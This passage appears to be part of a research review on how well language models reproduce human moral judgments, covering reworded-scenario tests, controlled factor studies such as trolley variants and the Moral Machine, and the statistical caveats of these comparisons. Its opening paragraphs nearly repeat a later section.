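The standard deviation of people's ratings was above 2 for 23 of the 30 reworded scenarios, but for only three of the originals. The largest was 2.93, for the scenario about rightfully convicted prisoners. Some raters may have thought that a campaign for early release can be merciful, and others may have misread "rightfully" as the more usual "wrongfully". If some did misread it, people also rely on familiar wording some of the time, though much less than GPT-4o-mini.

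Confusion alone would pull people's averages toward zero, since a person who doesn't understand a sentence may well choose the middle of the scale. The average for the aliens (-0.06), for example, could mean that people judged the act neutral or that nobody knew how to answer. But confusion can't explain averages that end up clearly on the other side of zero. Four items moved at least a full point past it: the prisoners, the marathon, the rats and the mosquito. People's answer to the mosquito item is sensible even though the item is absurd. GPT-4o-mini kept its original verdict on all four.

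If the strangest items caused GPT-4o-mini's failure, dropping them should improve its agreement with people. A strict reader might exclude 13: the wheelchair, the aliens, the mosquito, the tree, the doll, laying off enemy troops, building an extension on a city, removing pizza from a dead body, whipping a pony with a blade of grass, leaving children in a car for two seconds, painting a neighbor's dog, shaving a leg in sympathy with a cancer patient, and driving one second out of the way. On the remaining 17, the correlation between the model's average ratings and people's is 0.38, lower than the 0.53 for the full set. With so few items, the true correlation could be anywhere from about -0.1 to 0.7, and another reader would exclude different items. Still, this rough check provides no evidence that the absurd sentences caused the model's failure.

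Some of the same data are hard to explain this way, though. Four pairs account for more than half of the total change in GPT-4o-mini's ratings: the rats, the pizza, copying a classmate's notes instead of exam answers, and taking a wounded combatant's hand instead of breaking it. All four ratings moved in the right direction. If the model had only compared the sentence with the original scenario, its ratings should not have moved 2.37 points for the rats and 0.05 for the prisoners.

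Schröder and colleagues could answer that killing rats and copying notes are common phrases with milder associations in the training text, while few people write about rightfully convicted prisoners. That seems plausible to me for these four pairs, but it makes the theory harder to test, because outsiders cannot measure how close a sentence is to a model's full training text.

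## Rewording scenarios so that the human verdict changes

A model can rate a published scenario correctly by responding to the act described or to wording that resembles other text about good or bad acts. To tell these apart, a researcher can change a few words so that the sentence looks nearly the same but describes a different act. Schröder and colleagues did this in 2025 to 30 of the 464 scenarios from the original comparison. People's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points on the nine-point scale, while the ratings of four language models moved by 0.42 to 1.25. In a 2026 reply, a group that includes three of the four researchers who reported the 0.95 result attributed much of the models' failure to sentences that people also found confusing.

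### Why a model might follow the wording

The prediction comes from a standard idea in machine learning. A system generalizes when it does a task well on inputs that were not in its training data. There is good reason to expect this when the new inputs come from the same source as the training data, such as when a program trained on one hospital's X-rays reads more X-rays from that hospital.

Schröder and colleagues argue that for a language model, the relevant similarity is between sequences of tokens, because it is trained only on such sequences. A prompt that resembles the training text should get a continuation that does too, but nothing guarantees that a sentence with a new meaning will get the rating people would give it. They concede that post-training rewards answers people find appropriate, but think their point still holds because that training also works on text.

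They cite similar failures from earlier work. Many language models treated "good" and "bad" as very similar, although the words are opposites. Other studies tested whether models can track what someone else believes. In a typical test, a person sees a closed container with a misleading label and so expects the wrong contents. One researcher reported that models did about as well on such tests as nine-year-olds. When other researchers made the container transparent, so that the person could see inside, models failed to account for the change and gave absurd answers.

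Models aren't guaranteed to succeed on new meanings, for the reason given in the argument, but it doesn't follow that they will fail. A model computes its answer from the whole sentence, and one token, such as "not", can change the answer completely. Only an experiment can show how often models respond correctly to a small change in wording.

### Thirty pairs of sentences

Schröder and colleagues first put all 30 scenarios into the same form, so that "You see a man lashing his pony" became "Person X lashed his pony". They then wrote a second version of each, with similar wording but a different meaning. The smallest change was a single letter, so that Person X cut the beard off a local elder to "shave" him instead of to "shame" him.

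The researchers recruited 400 Americans through Prolific and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the originals or the rewordings, so nobody could compare the two versions of a sentence. The researchers told participants that some behaviors might seem bizarre and that surprising words were not errors, and asked them to give a rating anyway. The models received the same instructions plus some rated examples, and each model answered ten times.

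Three of the models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1 70B. The fourth, Centaur, was the most interesting because it was designed to simulate people. Marcel Binz and colleagues made it by further training Llama-3.1 70B on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. They claimed in 2025 that it could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language", which includes an experiment made up of thirty sentences and a rating scale.

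On the original scenarios, all four models agreed with people almost perfectly. On the reworded ones, agreement fell sharply:

| | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, rewordings | Correlation between own two sets of ratings | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
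| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

The correlation of 0.53 between GPT-4o-mini's and people's ratings of the reworded scenarios is not evidence of partial success, because the model's ratings of the *original* scenarios correlate 0.52 with those same human ratings. For GPT-3.5, the correlation was slightly lower when the model rated the reworded scenarios (0.46) than when it rated the originals (0.51). Only Llama and Centaur improved noticeably with the new wording, from 0.55 to 0.64 and from 0.56 to 0.61.

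A rater who ignored the new words and went by the old verdicts would still score well above zero, because the rewordings rarely turned a good act into a terrible one. In the published averages, people's ratings come to 0.96 for the rewordings of good acts and -0.37 for the rewordings of bad acts, so the old verdicts still put many of the new acts in roughly the right order.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the reworded scenarios correlate at 0.98 with people's ratings of the originals. Rewording changed the sign of people's average rating in eight of the 30 pairs, but it never changed the sign of GPT-4o-mini's.

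### How strong the result is for Llama and Centaur

The evidence is weaker for the two models that did best. To test whether people's two sets of ratings were less alike than a model's, Schröder and colleagues used a standard formula for comparing correlations:

$$z = \frac{\operatorname{artanh}(r_1) - \operatorname{artanh}(r_2)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-3} + \frac{1}{n-3}}}$$

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two correlations, *n* is the number of scenarios, and the function artanh spreads out correlations near 1, where small differences mean more. For Llama (0.80) and people (0.54), with 30 scenarios, the difference is 1.82 standard errors. That would be significant in a single one-sided test, but the researchers made eight comparisons. After they corrected for that number, the *p*-value was 0.28 for Llama and 0.12 for Centaur, so neither difference was significant. The differences for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini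 remained significant.

This is partly because there were only 30 scenarios. With 60 scenarios and the same correlations, the difference for Llama would have remained significant after the correction.

Schröder and colleagues also tested whether one line could describe both people and a model. For each pair, they plotted the rating of the reworded version against the rating of the original. If people and the model responded to the rewordings in the same way, a single line would fit both sets of points about as well as two separate lines. Two lines fitted significantly better for Llama (*p* = 0.007) and for Centaur (*p* = 0.003). The line for people is fairly flat. When they rated one original a point higher than another, they rated its reworded version only about a quarter of a point higher.

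Llama and Centaur also differ from people, but they responded to the new wording more than the OpenAI models did. Their shifts were uneven across scenarios. Centaur's had a standard deviation of 1.47, larger than their average of 1.25, so it moved a lot on some scenarios and hardly at all on others. People's shifts were larger on average and more consistent, with a standard deviation of 1.08.

Centaur's and Llama's ratings of the reworded scenarios correlate at 0.92, and Llama agreed with people slightly better. Training Centaur on ten million human responses seems to have made no difference here.

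They may make a difference elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, a later study by Binz and colleagues used about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants and found that Centaur agreed much better with people even on tasks absent from its training. Those tasks came from many kinds of behavioral experiments, including economic games and reasoning problems. Training on many experiments could well help with a new experiment of a familiar type without helping with a sentence about rightfully convicted prisoners. Even so, the claim about "any experiment" was too strong.

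### What people made of the new sentences

The average results conceal a very mixed set of items. In the table, the words in italics replaced the ones in brackets:

| Reworded act | People, original → reworded | GPT-4o-mini, original → reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *rightfully* (wrongfully) convicted prisoners | 2.60 → -1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| *Running* (taking a shortcut) on a marathon course in order to win | -2.51 → 1.22 | -3.80 → -3.90 |
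| Setting traps to kill *rats* (stray cats) | -2.78 → 1.24 | -3.96 → -1.59 |
| Shielding one's *money* (partner) from debris in an earthquake | 3.12 → 0.00 | 4.00 → 3.85 |
| Paying debts before buying *food for one's children* (things for oneself) | 2.56 → -0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly *mosquito* (neighbor) | -2.36 → 1.22 | -3.47 → -3.28 |
| Blocking one's wife from leaving *earth* (home) or interacting with *aliens* (others) | -3.00 → -0.06 | -3.98 → -3.67 |
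| Rescuing *a tree from an injured kitten* (an injured kitten from a tree) | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair *into* (across) a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

The first five are reasonable tests. It's easy to picture someone protecting money from falling debris, and it's clear why that is less admirable than protecting a partner. GPT-4o-mini rated the two almost the same. It also rated running a marathon to win as slightly worse than cheating in one.

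Other items are hard to interpret. People rated helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection as a good act. Taken literally, this would endanger him, so many of them probably read "into" as "across". If the model made the same mistake, we can't use the item to tell whether the model follows the meaning. People also gave -1.62 to shaking a crying baby doll until it was damaged and its battery died. That is a harsh rating for breaking a toy, and some of them may have missed the word "doll".

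The raters also disagreed more about the reworded scenarios. The standard deviation of their ratings was above 2 for 23 of the 30, but for only three of the originals. The largest was 2.93, for the campaign on behalf of rightfully convicted prisoners. Some raters may have thought that such a campaign can be merciful. Others may have misread "rightfully" as "wrongfully", the more usual word before "convicted". If so, people also sometimes rely on familiar wording, though much less than GPT-4o-mini does.

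Confusion on its own would pull people's averages toward zero, since a person who doesn't understand a sentence may well choose the middle of the scale. An average near zero, like the one for the aliens (-0.06), could therefore mean that the act is neutral or that nobody knew what to say. But confusion can't explain averages that end up clearly on the other side of zero. Four moved more than a full point past it: the prisoners, the marathon, the rats and the mosquito. People's answer to the mosquito item is sensible even though the item is absurd. GPT-4o-mini stayed on its original side for all four.

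A rough check is to drop the strangest items and see whether agreement improves. A strict reader might exclude 13: the wheelchair, the aliens, the mosquito, the tree, the doll, laying off enemy troops, building an extension on a city, removing pizza from a dead body, whipping a pony with a blade of grass, leaving children in a car for two seconds, painting a neighbor's dog, shaving a leg on learning of a partner's cancer, and driving one second out of the way. On the remaining 17, GPT-4o-mini's average ratings correlate with people's at 0.38, compared with 0.53 for the full set. With so few items, the true correlation could be anywhere from about -0.1 to 0.7, and another reader would exclude different items. Still, there is no sign that the absurd sentences caused this model's failure.

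However, the same data are hard to reconcile with the wording explanation. Four pairs account for more than half of the total change in GPT-4o-mini's ratings: the rats, the pizza, copying a classmate's notes instead of exam answers, and taking a wounded combatant's hand instead of breaking it. All four ratings moved in the right direction. If the model only matched each sentence to the original scenario, its ratings should not have changed by 2.37 points for the rats and 0.05 for the prisoners.

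Perhaps "killing rats" and "copying notes" are common phrases with milder associations in the training text, while few people write about rightfully convicted prisoners. That would preserve the explanation but make it harder to test, because outsiders cannot measure how close a sentence is to everything a company trained its model on.

### The reply from the authors of the 0.95 result

In their 2026 reply, Dillion, Liu and colleagues object that people can't give meaningful moral judgments of sentences like the one about the tree and the kitten. They separate two questions that a rewording test can mix up: whether a model changes its rating when the moral meaning changes, and whether the new sentence is clear enough for people's ratings to be worth matching.

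Danica Dillion, Niket Tandon and Kurt Gray wrote both this reply and the 2023 article, so they were defending their own result, which is a reason to look closely at the analysis. They do report several findings that don't help their case.

They wrote 72 rewordings of their own, which change how much an act helps, how much it harms, how vulnerable the victim is, or whether the agent acts on purpose. These are roughly the features that the 2023 article had proposed as the basis of moral judgment. The 727 Americans who supplied the ratings also judged how confusing the sentences were. The models' agreement with people dropped only a little:

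| Model | Correlation, originals | Correlation, rewordings | Typical error, originals | Typical error, rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The typical errors are root-mean-square errors in points on the scale. The average absolute error, pooled across the models, was 0.08 points larger for the rewordings, which is not a significant difference.

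GPT-4o-mini had a correlation of 0.53 on one study's rewordings and 0.94 on the other's. The correlation therefore depends heavily on the choice of sentences, and getting the higher figure doesn't require a newer model.

However, the correlations could also be high because the rewordings didn't change people's ratings much. Dillion, Liu and colleagues do not report how far those ratings moved between the two versions of each scenario. If a rewording makes a cruel act somewhat crueler, a model can ignore the change and still be nearly right. In the earlier experiment, a model that ignored every change would have scored about 0.52, so 0.94 would have been impressive there. If people's ratings of the 72 originals and their rewordings correlate at 0.9, such a model would score close to 0.9 here. The article also doesn't include the 72 sentences, so readers can't judge how much they changed. The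 team could mostly resolve this by reporting the correlation between people's ratings of the old and new versions, for which it already has the data.

### Whether confusion explains the failure

The reply also re-examined the 30 earlier pairs, with new raters and the same four models. People did find those rewordings more confusing, rating their confusion at 2.70 on average, compared with 1.45 for the originals and 1.58 for the 72 new rewordings. If the raters used the same 1-to-7 scale that the researchers gave the models, 2.70 is still on the clear side of the midpoint of 4.

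The models again did worse on the reworded versions. Their average error was 1.08 points larger than on the originals, so the failure appeared in a second study, run by researchers with every reason to hope that it wouldn't. They then asked how much of this gap would remain between two versions that were equally clear and equally divisive. In symbols, they fitted

$$e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}} = b_0 + b_1\,(c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{old}}) + b_2\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})$$

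where *e* is the models' error on a scenario, *c* is how confusing people found it and *s* is the standard deviation of people's ratings. The number of interest is *b*₀, the gap that is left when the two versions don't differ in confusion or disagreement:

| Adjusted for | Remaining gap in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.08 | 0.69 to 1.47 |
| Confusion | 0.63 | 0.06 to 1.20 |
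| Confusion and disagreement | 0.44 | -0.21 to 1.08 |

Dillion, Liu and colleagues emphasize that the last figure is no longer significant, and conclude that unstable human ratings probably caused a large part of the failure. The interval includes zero, but it also includes 1.08, the full original gap. Thirty pairs are too few to tell whether the adjustment removed all of the problem or none of it. Since nearly all the rewordings were probably more confusing than their originals, the estimate for equally clear pairs is also based on very little data.

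It's also doubtful that researchers should adjust for confusion here. A sentence that closely resembles a familiar one but means something else tends to be confusing because of that mismatch, which is what the experiment was designed to test. Adjusting for confusion could therefore remove a genuine failure along with the noise. The same goes for disagreement, since people may disagree about a scenario simply because it is morally difficult. The researchers who replied partly accept this, writing that their analysis doesn't rule out that models get worse as items get harder.

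Sampling error also explains little of the gap between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and people's. The original experiment had about 187 raters per version, so ratings with a standard deviation of 2.2 give an average with a standard error of about 0.16 points. GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed from people's average by more than five points in both the prisoners and marathon scenarios.

In the reply, GPT-5 also predicted how confusing people would find each of 204 scenarios. Its predictions correlated 0.81 with people's ratings, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.31 for GPT-3.5. This finding is harder to reconcile with the idea that models follow wording alone, because if GPT-5 had processed the sentence about the tree as if it were the familiar one about the kitten, it should have called it clear. But it might have flagged the sentence because the sequence of words is improbable, which requires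 no grasp of what it means. Either way, researchers can use the predictions to find unclear items before paying for human ratings, which is one of the uses that the 2023 article recommended.

### Changes that should make no difference

A model that changes its rating after every small edit would pass a test made up only of edits that change the meaning, so a model also has to keep its rating the same when an edit leaves the meaning unchanged.

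*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this second kind, using dilemmas in which people ask an online forum whether they were in the wrong. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each dilemma while preserving the moral conflict. Some versions drop a sentence or alter a trivial detail, and some retell the story in the third person. Others add a short remark meant to shift the blame, such as a mention that other people agree with the narrator. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered dilemmas. Both found the conflict intact in every one, and 94% also passed all the checks for unintended changes and unnatural wording. A similar check on the 30 pairs would probably have caught the tree and the kitten.

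The 2026 reply doesn't cover this kind of stability. It states that the study did not vary formatting or other superficial features, which earlier research has found can change a model's answers.

### Newer models

The newest model in either experiment is a version of GPT-5 from August 2025. Nobody appears to have published results for the 30 pairs on the leading models of 2026. The reply gives only pooled errors for those pairs, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 rates the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as people do or makes the same mistake as GPT-4o-mini.

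Newer models may do better. In the reply's comparison, GPT-5 had smaller errors than the two older OpenAI models on both the original and the reworded scenarios. But progress on other tasks doesn't guarantee better simulation. The Decoder reports that, in the study by Binz and colleagues, models trained only to predict text became better at predicting human answers with each generation, while the versions trained as assistants fell further behind them. Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced accuracy the most. A newer assistant may therefore interpret "rightfully" correctly and still give the answer it was trained to give rather than the average answer of 187 people on Prolific.

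Repeating the study would be easy because Schröder and colleagues put all their human and model ratings online, but a 2026 model may have been trained on those ratings. A safer study would use new pairs of scenarios, collect people's ratings after the models have answered, and report how much people's verdicts changed for each pair.

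## Varying one moral factor at a time

Changing even a few words of a published scenario can alter several things at once, such as the victim, the motive and the clarity of the sentence. A controlled experiment changes one moral factor, a feature that might affect people's judgment, and keeps the rest of the scenario fixed. Researchers can then compare how much people's answers shift with how much a model's do. When the factor is obvious, such as the number of lives an act saves, models' answers usually shift in the same direction as people's. But they often shift more than people's do, and models miss some of the subtler distinctions that psychologists designed these experiments to detect.

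### An intended harm and a side effect

Two versions of the trolley problem differ only in what stops the trolley. A runaway trolley is heading toward five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track that rejoins the main track just in front of them. A large man is standing on the side track. In the first version, his body would stop the trolley. In the second, a boulder behind him would stop it, and he would die because he is in the way.

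In the first version, the bystander's plan works only if the trolley hits the man, so the harm to him is intended. In the second version, the harm is a side effect, since the plan would work just as well if he jumped out of the way.

Suppose that people and three invented models call pulling the lever permissible at these rates, so that the effect is the second rate minus the first:

| | Intended harm | Side effect | Effect in points |
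|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 65% | 15 |
| Model X | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| Model Y | 70% | 85% | 15 |
| Model Z | 10% | 95% | 85 |

Model X's judgments are closest to people's on each version, but they don't change with the factor. Model Y is 20 points too lenient on both versions, but the difference between its two results exactly matches the human difference. A researcher using Model Z would correctly conclude that the distinction matters but would overestimate its effect by a factor of nearly six.

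A long list of varied acts could easily hide these differences. Both versions in this pair describe the same act in almost the same words, so it doesn't help a model to tell good acts from bad ones or to pick up on emotional vocabulary.

### Stories coded by factor

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested several such distinctions using 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. Of these stories, 144 were about what caused an event and 62 were about whether an act was morally permissible. Two experts recorded which factors each story contained, and 25 people answered yes or no to each story's question.

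In one moral story, a teenager is about to accidentally set off an explosive charge, and the only way to save the crowd is to drop a cinderblock on his head. The experts coded dropping the block as an intended harm, inflicted by personal force on someone who would have died anyway. Of the people asked, 72% called it permissible.

To estimate a factor's effect, Nie and colleagues took the average share of "yes" answers in stories that had it and subtracted the average in stories that didn't. People generally find a harm more permissible when it is a side effect, but none of the models clearly did. People are also less willing to accept harm caused by personal force, such as a push, and only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared this tendency. These two models and the first version of Claude were also much more accepting of harm that would have happened anyway than the other models were.

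People were more accepting of an act when it also saved the person acting, whereas text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were more accepting when it saved only others.

Nie and colleagues sorted answers into yes, no and ambiguous. Text-davinci-003, the model that had produced the correlation of 0.95, matched people on only 20% of the moral stories. GPT-4, the best model, matched them on 42%. Calling every story ambiguous would have matched them on 47%, because people were split on 29 of the 62 stories.

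Part of the problem is that models lack the spread of opinion found among people, so they can't match human responses to stories that divide people. But text-davinci-003 also did poorly on stories where a clear majority agreed. Given one story that people accepted and one that they rejected, it assigned a higher probability of "yes" to the accepted one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

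These estimates compare different stories, so they isolate a single factor less well than the trolley pair does. Stories with intended harms may also differ from stories with side effects in other ways, which makes it harder to tell what produced a given tendency, although people and models did read the same stories.

The evidence on personal force is also somewhat mixed. *A moral Turing test* (2026) reports that text-davinci-003 and its predecessor reproduced the familiar difference in judgments of diverting a trolley and pushing someone in front of it. Those two dilemmas are among the most discussed in moral psychology, so the models may have learned the usual answers without learning a general rule about force.

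Nie and colleagues also asked models to name the factors in each story after showing them some examples. Text-davinci-002 was right 71% of the time on the moral stories. This casts some doubt on the suggestion by Dillion and colleagues that a model which picks up the structural features of a scenario should judge it as people do, because a model can often identify a feature without giving it the weight that people do.

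### Eight studies and four models

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, kept the original controlled designs. They reran eight published studies on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, usually collecting 100 answers from each model. GPT-4 agreed with people best overall, but how well it reproduced their pattern varied a lot between studies:

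| Study | GPT-4's correlation with people | People's pattern in GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|
| When deceiving someone is allowed | 0.96 | Present, with less disagreement |
| Whether someone broke a rule | 0.92 | Present |
| Blame after a good or bad outcome | 0.84 | Present, exaggerated |
| Who caused an event | 0.68 | Half present |
| Whether consent was valid | 0.58 | Absent |

Another of the eight studies presented the case of the company chairman, which Park and colleagues had also used. The chairman approves a program to make money and says he doesn't care about its side effect, which is to harm the environment in one version and to help it in the other. Among people, 82% said he brought about the side effect intentionally when it was harmful, compared with 23% when it was helpful. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro answered "intentionally" every time in the harmful version and never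 in the helpful one, a difference of 100 percentage points, compared with 59 among people.

Outcomes also affected the models' judgments more than people's. People who learn that a risky act ended badly tend to judge it more harshly than people who learn that it ended well. Almeida and colleagues measured this effect with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. The largest effect among people was 0.83, while the effects for GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 ranged from 1.43 to 5.97.

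In the study of consent, a character either thinks a decision through, is able to but doesn't bother, or is unable to. People rated consent at least as valid when the character didn't bother (6.38) as when the character thought it through (5.98), and clearly less valid when the character was unable to (4.78). All three models that gave enough usable answers rated consent as less valid when the character didn't bother than when the character thought it through. This agrees with the usual view among philosophers and lawyers that valid consent must be autonomous, which is a reasonable position for an assistant to take but doesn't correctly predict people's ratings.

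The study of causes was harder because the effect of one factor depended on another. Suzy and Billy both arrive at a room with a motion detector, and in some versions Billy's boss has forbidden him to be there. Breaking the rule makes people call Billy more of a cause if the alarm needs two people to set it off, but less of a cause if one person is enough.

GPT-4 and Gemini Pro rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause in both situations. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 showed the reversal, but the effect was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Across the 16 versions of the stories, Claude's average ratings had a correlation of -0.01 with people's. GPT-4's had the highest correlation of any model, so a researcher who chose a model by this measure would have picked one that did not show the reversal the study was about.

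### Doing nothing and answering "no"

People tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) examined whether models share this preference for inaction in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the study compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. They were also more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good.

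A second study, with 474 people, used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas and found another bias. Most of the models leaned toward answering "no" however the question was worded, but people did not.

The two biases are easy to confuse, because someone who answers "no" to "Should you act?" might be rejecting the action or just favoring the word. Asking the question both ways separates them. Suppose a model supports acting in 20% of its answers when "yes" means acting, and in 60% when "no" means acting. Then

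$$\text{support for acting} = \frac{20 + 60}{2} = 40\%, \qquad \text{pull toward "no"} = \frac{60 - 20}{2} = 20 \text{ points}$$

A researcher who asked only the first question would report 20% support, and one who asked only the second would report 60%.

A bias toward answering "no" matters less when a researcher compares two versions with the same question, because it lowers both figures and largely cancels out. It no longer cancels out when answers reach the end of the scale. If a model answers "no" every time to both versions, the measured effect is zero, even if a more neutral question might have revealed one. This could explain some of the missing side-effect judgments among the older models, but not the chairman result, because three models answered "yes" every time in the harmful version.

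In a third study, Cheung and colleagues tested 491 people and found both biases in models' answers to everyday dilemmas from an internet forum. A fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had strong biases toward inaction and "no". The version trained only to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur, the version trained on people's answers in experiments. The biases therefore probably come from post-training for chatbot use, at least in Llama. Centaur also has an advantage here that it lacked on the reworded scenarios.

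### Nine factors in one dilemma

The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which people decided whom an autonomous car should spare in an unavoidable accident. It varied nine factors at once, including the age and number of the people at risk. Researchers can estimate each factor's effect separately when a design assigns factors at random, because the other differences between scenarios average out over many cases.

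Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, put such dilemmas to four models and found that their preferences were broadly similar to those of humans but more uncompromising. The follow-up by bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models, most of them on 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios each. In the results below, 0 means no preference, and a value of 0.6 for humans over pets would mean that the car spared the humans in 80% of such choices and the pets in 20%. A range appears where the article gives more than one figure for humans.

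| Preference | People | GPT-4 | Most GPT-4o models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 | 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6–0.7 | over 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Young over old | 0.5 | – | 0.2 |
| Law-abiding over law-breaking | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | -0.1 | -0.1 |
| Women over men | 0.1–0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | over 0.5 |

GPT-4 almost always saved humans over pets, while people did so less consistently. Both generations of model greatly overstated how much people care about the law and about protecting pedestrians. GPT-4o gave less weight to youth than people do, and both slightly favored unfit people.

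Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, dispute findings of this kind. They show that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can change models' moral choices, and conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgments don't hold up.

The objection weakens some of these estimates more than others. If each kind of victim appears equally often under each label, a habit of choosing one label pulls the estimates toward zero. That habit could therefore explain a weak preference, such as GPT-4o's for the young, but could hardly produce one above 0.9. Other effects of wording could still push an estimate in either direction, and testing a single prompt format can't reveal them.

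### Inflated effects and missing interactions

The largest comparison covers far more than morality. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, reran 156 scenario experiments from 50 articles in psychology and management journals, using as many model answers as the original studies had human participants. They counted a significant human finding as replicated if the model's effect was also significant and in the same direction.

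They separated main effects from interactions. A main effect is the overall difference that one factor makes. An interaction is the extent to which the effect of one factor depends on another, as with Billy and the motion detector. For two factors that are each absent (0) or present (1), it is a difference between differences:

$$\text{interaction} = (\bar{y}_{11} - \bar{y}_{01}) - (\bar{y}_{10} - \bar{y}_{00})$$

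| | Main effects replicated | Interactions replicated | Effect size relative to people's | Significant main effects where people showed none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73% | 46% | 1.9 times | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 62% | 3.2 times | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76% | 63% | 2.4 times | 83% |

*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) found a wider gap in 133 findings from media research, with 76% of main effects replicated but only 27% of interactions. Some of these failures may reflect errors in the original findings, since interactions need larger samples to detect and also replicate less often when researchers repeat a study with new people. Models do reproduce some interactions. In the study of rule-breaking by Almeida and colleagues, people cared much more about whether an act defeated a rule's purpose when that purpose was good, and all four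 models reproduced this.

The last column of the table is more worrying for researchers who hope to discover effects with a model. A model's answers vary so little that a trivial difference between two conditions can be statistically significant, and researchers can add as many runs as they like. Statistical significance in simulated data is therefore weak evidence that people would show the effect. Cui and colleagues suggest that a model might reveal real effects that noisy human data obscured, because it never gets tired or distracted. That may be true of a few effects.

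Cui and colleagues also examined why the effects were too large. The standard deviations of GPT-4's answers were on average 45% smaller than people's, which alone would multiply Cohen's *d* by about 1.8. But the raw differences between conditions were also about two and a half times as large, so restoring a realistic spread of answers would remove only part of the exaggeration. GPT-4 had also overestimated effects in the forecasts of unpublished experiments.

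GPT-4 seems to be weaker on race than on moral topics. It replicated 42% of main effects involving race and 77% of the others, but Cui and colleagues found no significant drop for studies involving ethics. They adapted the prompts for 35% of the studies, often because a model's answers hadn't reflected the change under study. These adaptations don't appear to have raised the success rate, since GPT-4 did slightly better on the studies without them.

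These experiments are also becoming less useful for testing models. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes a model trained partly on material from them, so its success on them would not show that it can handle new experiments.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also exaggerated a human inconsistency in evaluating other people's reasoning. In earlier research, people correctly judged that a surgeon was more likely to be a man, then condemned someone else for saying so. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found that both models did the same and condemned the other person more harshly than people had.

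### Context and combinations of acts

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. They changed a dilemma in one of three ways, by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the reader's family. To reduce the influence of labels and wording, they averaged over three question formats and both orders of the options.

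Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. The 132 people in the comparison survey shifted by similar amounts: 12 points for family, 11 for suffering and 8 for benefits. Most models responded most strongly to benefits, the factor that moved people least.

Sauter and Schirmer also compared the shifts scenario by scenario. Even for GPT-4o-mini, which agreed closely with people on the unaltered dilemmas, the shifts correlated with people's at only 0.28 to 0.50. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correlations were 0.09 to 0.40. They conclude that agreement on the original cases doesn't imply agreement about what should change a verdict.

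That conclusion is plausible, but the survey is too small to establish it. It covered 20 scenarios in four versions each, so about 33 people judged each version if the groups were equal. The random error in the human shift for one scenario could then be as large as 12 points, about the size of the shifts. Even predictions that matched the true shifts exactly would correlate poorly with such noisy measurements. The order of the three human averages is uncertain for the same reason.

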